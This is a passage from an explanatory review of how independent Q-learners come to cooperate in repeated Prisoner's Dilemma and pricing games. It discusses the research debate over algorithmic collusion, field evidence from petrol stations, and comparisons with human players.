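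The memoryless softmax learners that Goll and colleagues studied showed a similar delay before their cooperation broke down.

### Learners that explore at different rates

Coupling depends on the players switching together, so it should weaken if one explores more than the other. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) tested this on the same payoffs with gamma at 0.95 and alpha at 0.1. He combined twenty values of g with twenty exploration rates for each player, and ran each combination 50 to 100 times.

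Large differences between the players' exploration rates made coupling less likely. The player that explores more learns sooner that defecting against a cooperator brings a higher reward, and it exploits the other player until that player's value for cooperating has fallen too. No coupling appeared below g = 1.4, although the averaged model allows it there at low exploration rates. Conjeaud notes that his detection method may have missed some cases.

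He also proved that when only one player explores, both learn to defect, and the player that never explores earns more than P on average because the other occasionally cooperates by chance. If neither explores, some starting values lock both players into cooperation. Conjeaud also treated the exploration rates as choices made by the learners' owners. Except when neither explores, the owners' equilibrium rates were higher than the rates that would have maximised their joint payoff.

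### Learning failure or collusion?

Economists study these learners partly because firms might use similar programs to set prices, and they disagree about what to call the cooperation. In the first version of *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Xu and Zhao attribute it to insufficient learning. They argue that the programs have failed to learn the equilibrium, not that they have learned a strategy that sustains high payoffs. By this account, cooperation is an artefact of limited memory and too little exploration, and a better learner would stop cooperating.

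Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling a form of collusion even though nobody intends it. They argue that its outcomes look the same as those of a market in which firms punish each other but observe each other imperfectly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also defines algorithmic collusion by its outcome, as prices above the competitive level, but distinguishes this from a narrower sense in which the firms' joint behaviour sustains those prices.

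In the four-round example, the second player's chance defection brought it payoffs of 3.8, 1.8, 2 and 3.6, a total of 11.2, compared with 14.4 for cooperating throughout. The defection lowered its total payoff, as a punishment would, which supports the claim that the outcomes look alike. Conjeaud similarly compares Q-learning to tit-for-tat, because a Q-learner leaves room for cooperation but turns to defection if the other player exploits it for long enough. Its Q-values reflect past play even if it cannot observe the last round.

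The resemblance is limited, because a win-stay, lose-shift player retaliates after any defection, while a memoryless learner does so only when its two values happen to be close. If the first player had valued cooperation 0.2 more than defection, instead of 0.05, it would have kept cooperating, and the second player would have gained from defecting. This difference matters for predicting how long cooperation will last and whether updating the values of both actions would end it, though it may not matter to customers paying the higher prices in the meantime.

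### What one round of memory changes

Learners don't need memory to cooperate at a high rate. At g = 1.8 and epsilon = 0.1, the averaged model implies that two memoryless players both cooperate in about 90 percent of rounds, compared with 82 percent for two players using win-stay, lose-shift. Memory also doesn't greatly widen the range of payoffs that support cooperation in this game. With gamma at 0.95 and no exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for g above about 1.34, close to the 1.4 at which Conjeaud began to detect coupling. Observing cooperation in this game therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

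With less favourable payoffs, memory can matter more. Waltman and Kaymak report that Sandholm and Crites's memoryless learners always learned to defect, whereas their learners with memory cooperated to some extent. Sandholm and Crites used a scaled version of the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which makes the two sides of the softmax condition equal. In the other game where the two sides are equal, none of Waltman and Kaymak's 50 softmax pairs cooperated at alpha = 0.2, the learning rate Sandholm and Crites used.

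Learners with and without memory differ most clearly when they update all their values at the same pace. Learners without memory then stop cooperating. In Barfuss and Meylahn's noise-free model, which also updates this way, learners with one round of memory still reached win-stay, lose-shift from many starting values. Memory gives players a reason to cooperate even when their estimates are accurate.

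Whether or not the learners have memory, very high exploration prevents cooperation, and a low alpha helps epsilon-greedy learners keep cooperating after a stray defection.

Other findings do not carry over between learners with and without memory. For memoryless epsilon-greedy learners, a low alpha can only postpone defection, and making exploration ever rarer leads to defection in the long run. With memory, rarer exploration makes the win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium easier to sustain, although learners may take longer to reach it. A high gamma can increase cooperation in both cases, but it gives only learners with memory an incentive to cooperate, so cooperation that rises with gamma is not by itself evidence of reciprocity.

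## Evidence from pricing programs and human players

The learners described so far choose between two actions, but a firm can choose among many prices. Two firms with similar products still face a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. They earn more if both charge a high price than if both charge a low one, but each can earn even more for a while by undercutting the other. Economists have therefore used pricing simulations to test whether independent Q-learners also cooperate when they have more choices.

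### Q-learners that set prices

The best-known simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms each make a product that costs 1 per unit, and customers buy one of the products or neither. A firm's share of the customers is

exp((2 − own price)/0.25) / [ exp((2 − own price)/0.25) + exp((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1 ]

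and its profit is that share multiplied by its price minus 1. A firm that cuts its price wins some of its rival's customers but not all of them, because the products differ.

In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, the price a monopolist would set. The profits below follow from the formula.

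| Prices | Profit per round | Equivalent payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 each | R |
| One cuts to 1.66, its most profitable cut | 0.41 for that firm | T |
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 each | P |

With these payoffs, the two-action formulas give gamma thresholds of about 0.65 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.39 for grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues set gamma at 0.95, so even one round of competitive pricing would deter a price cut.

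Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous round. This gives 225 states and 3,375 Q-values, compared with four states and eight Q-values in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both programs explored at the rate epsilon = exp(−beta × t), where t is the number of rounds played, so they started with completely random prices. In the main experiment beta was 0.000004, which halved epsilon about every 173,000 rounds. A run ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took from about 400,000 to several million rounds.

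Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain, which is 0 percent at competitive profits and 100 percent at monopoly profits. They tried 10,000 combinations of alpha and beta, with 1,000 runs each, and the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination. The average gain was 85 percent in the main experiment, where alpha was 0.15, and fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

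High profits depended on a high gamma and on memory. When gamma was 0.35, the gain was only 16 percent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. Programs without memory also gained little more than rounding would explain. This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which memoryless learners cooperated most of the time.

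### Forcing one program to cut its price

High prices alone don't show that the programs deter each other from undercutting. To test for deterrence, Calvano and colleagues let the programs finish learning, then forced one to make its most profitable price cut for one round. Both programs then followed their learned strategies.

The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program forced to make it in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. When prices started at 1.78, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this pattern makes sense as punishment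 but would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

The programs never learned grim trigger. Their strategies punished and then forgave, as win-stay, lose-shift does, but returned to high prices more gradually. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, found a closer match to win-stay, lose-shift in a simpler market. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and sixty customers buy from the cheapest seller and pay at most 4. Werner selected the program with the best combination of profit and resistance to exploitation. It charged 4 if both sellers had just charged 4 or both had just charged 1, and 1 otherwise. This is win-stay, lose-shift, with a price of 4 as cooperation and 1 as defection. The 100 best two-firm programs all used it. Across all the learning rates and exploration schedules Werner tried, about 34 percent of programs used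 it or a version with other prices.

The two-action formula also suggests why a third firm makes cooperation harder. Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each. Undercutting to 3 earns 180, and a round of punishment at a price of 1 earns 30. The gain from undercutting is 60 and the later loss is 90, so win-stay, lose-shift works if gamma is above 0.67. Werner set gamma at 0.95. With three firms, each earns 80 at the high price and 20 during punishment. Undercutting still earns 180, so the gain is 100, but one round of punishment costs 60. Two rounds would cost 111 after discounting, which is more than the gain.

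In Werner's simulations, the average price fell from 3.97 with two firms to 2.26 with three. Of the best three-firm programs, 53 percent punished for longer than one round, and another 26 percent still used the selected program's one-round punishment. By this calculation, a well-informed rival could exploit the one-round programs, but Werner's selection score depends on high profits as well as best replies, so it does not rule them out.

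### Does the punishment keep prices high?

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that apparent collusion could result from imperfect exploration. Their learners bought and sold a storable good, as a battery operator does with electricity, and saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive.

In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) applied a similar argument to the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Early in a run, each program learns what its prices earn while the other program is also experimenting. These estimates can differ greatly from what the same prices would earn once both programs play their preferred actions. Because experimentation fades in both programs together, the errors can persist, and a program may never discover that undercutting its rival's current price would be more profitable. According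 to Lambin, joint experimentation and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and the punishments do not cause the high prices. This explanation resembles the one based on coupling between memoryless learners, but it also covers programs that settle on a constant price.

As evidence, Lambin reports that a memoryless version of the same model also produces prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues had found only a small excess without memory, which would be consistent with Lambin's mechanism but could not account for a profit gain of 85 percent.

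*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) had already answered an earlier version of the objection. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices among learners that had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion, because the programs are missing a chance to earn more. In genuine collusion, the programs keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation.

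One study compared two kinds of exploration in a market where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Some programs, like those of Asker and colleagues, explored only through optimistic starting values. Others started with neutral values and explored at random at a rate that fell over time.

| | Optimistic starting values | Fading random exploration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | Prices well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
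| One round of memory, gamma near 0 | High prices | Competitive prices |
| One round of memory, high gamma | High prices | More than 80% of monopoly profit |

With random exploration, the programs also punished forced price cuts. With optimistic starting values, programs that had no memory or a gamma near zero did not punish these cuts.

This shows that fading exploration in both programs need not produce high prices on its own. However, the exploration settings for the programs with memory are unclear. The paper gives a beta of 0.0004, which allows each program only about 2,500 random moves in total. That is plenty for a memoryless program, which has 15 Q-values, but less than one move per Q-value for a program with memory, which has 3,375. The printed beta may apply only to the memoryless programs.

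A calculation in the 2020 paper bears more directly on Lambin's claim. Calvano and colleagues held each program's final strategy fixed and worked out the best reply to it. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, both programs were already playing best replies in the states they reached, and the average loss from not playing a best reply was 0.2 percent across all runs. If the programs were overlooking profitable price cuts, those losses should be larger. The learned punishments would therefore deter even a well-informed rival in many runs. But the calculation doesn't show how prices rose in the first place, and joint experimentation may have contributed.

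A program that misses profitable price cuts should also be vulnerable to a better program. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit Q-learners that only seem to collude. They suggest that progress in algorithms could reduce the problem in some situations.

### Would owners choose cooperative settings?

Most of these simulations give both programs the same settings. *Artificial Collusion* criticises this assumption and argues that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to firms. If each owner chose settings for its own profit, the programs might never reach the conditions under which they cooperate.

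In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) modelled this choice as a game between two owners. Each owner picks an alpha, an epsilon and a gamma from ten possible values each, which gives a million combinations of settings between them. They ran 40 simulations of 40,000 rounds for each combination. An owner's payoff was its average profit over the run, including the learning period.

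Carissimo and colleagues found one equilibrium, in which both owners choose alpha = 0.12, epsilon = 0.278 and gamma = 0.22. The resulting prices fluctuate and are on average only slightly above the competitive level. In all the combinations with the highest joint profits, one program learned fast, explored often and had a high gamma, while the other had the opposite settings and earned more. They conclude that strongly collusive prices require "orchestration", meaning that the owners coordinate their settings.

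The conclusion depends on what the owners could choose. Each program saw its rival's last price but not its own, so it could not use win-stay, lose-shift. Carissimo and colleagues also say that fading exploration is not a best reply, but every setting they tested had a constant epsilon. Their runs lasted 40,000 rounds, a tenth as long as the shortest runs Calvano and colleagues needed.

When Carissimo and colleagues judged the programs by their performance after training, the equilibrium gamma rose from 0.22 to 0.99 and epsilon to 0.44. Owners who can train their programs in a simulator, without losing profits, may therefore prefer the patient learners that cooperation requires. Carissimo and colleagues object that this kind of training already involves coordination, because the programs have to learn together.

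Other studies of owners' choices also find that the most cooperative settings are hard to sustain. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) examines the Braess paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower. Owners did best jointly when they used identical settings, but an owner could gain by changing its own. In equilibrium, owners chose different settings, which led to little or no cooperation.

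*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies owners who deploy pretrained pricing programs for a limited time. Programs using upper confidence bounds, a method that gives a bonus to actions with uncertain values, colluded more than Q-learners overall. But a Q-learner with random starting values was a best reply to most of these programs, so an owner could gain by abandoning the more collusive method. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that owners can also set prices by hand, which may be a profitable deviation from collusion, and that ignoring this option could exaggerate the risk of collusion.

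Conjeaud's result for memoryless learners, that owners choose more exploration than would maximise their joint payoff, fits the same pattern.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied. Werner reports that they found profit margins rose in local markets with two or three stations when both rivals began using pricing algorithms. Werner's experiments with two sellers showed a similar pattern. Prices were about the same with one person and one program as with two people, and were much higher only with two programs.

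The data do not show which algorithms the stations used, because the software is usually proprietary. The rise in margins is therefore not evidence that Q-learners, or any temporal-difference learners, cooperated. Werner cites Assad and colleagues for petrol-pricing programs based on neural networks, which learn from existing data instead of by trial and error in the market. Two programs that follow fixed rules for matching each other's price cuts could also discourage undercutting without learning. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that studies of this kind, including one of Amazon sellers, typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the higher prices.

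Some firms use reinforcement learning to set prices. Werner cites a system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning, and a survey in which 27 percent of third-party pricing tools for online sellers were claimed to be self-learning. This evidence does not show whether these systems learn to cooperate with competitors.

### People in repeated games

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer tested whether the payoffs that lead Q-learners to cooperate also lead people to cooperate. He compared his simulations with laboratory experiments on 24 versions of the game with different payoffs and discount factors. In the laboratory, the discount factor gamma was the probability that the game continued for another round.

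Schaefer compared the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game with the share of Q-learning runs that ended in cooperative strategy pairs. The two had a correlation above 0.8. The correlation was highest around the seventh game and stayed above 0.8 afterwards, although few of the 24 versions had data for much longer sequences.

Schaefer also asked whether the frontier he had fitted to the simulations could predict when people cooperate. He compared it with a standard index based on how likely the other player must be to use grim trigger before cooperating is worthwhile. The two gave conflicting predictions for only one version of the game. In that version, fewer than half of the people cooperated, as the frontier predicted, but a single case is weak evidence that the frontier is the better predictor.

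A correlation across games shows that two groups respond similarly to changes in payoffs, but they may not cooperate equally often. If people cooperated exactly half as often as Q-learners in every game, the correlation would still be 1. The groups may also learn in different ways, because any player that cooperates more when the payoffs favor cooperation more will tend to produce a positive correlation. People know the payoffs before they start. With gamma at 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, so people reach their seventh game after about 24 rounds, whereas Schaefer's Q-learners played a million rounds.

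Schaefer's way of matching games to simulations is a further problem. He compared each laboratory game with the 100 simulations closest to it on two summary measures, one based on grim trigger's incentives and the other on his frontier. The payoffs did not have to match, and 14 of the 24 laboratory games had a reward for cooperation or a discount factor below the range he simulated. Win-stay, lose-shift meets Usui and Ueda's condition for an equilibrium in only eight of the 24 games. People who cooperated in the other 16 could not have been relying on that equilibrium, even if the Q-learners in the matched simulations were.

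Werner's experiments compared people and trained pricing programs in the same market. People playing in pairs faced a new opponent in each of three games, and their average price rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third. Pairs of programs averaged 3.97. With three sellers, people averaged 2.40 in their last game and programs averaged 2.26, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding a third seller therefore lowered prices by 0.44 among experienced people and by 1.72 among programs, so market size affected cooperation much more among programs.
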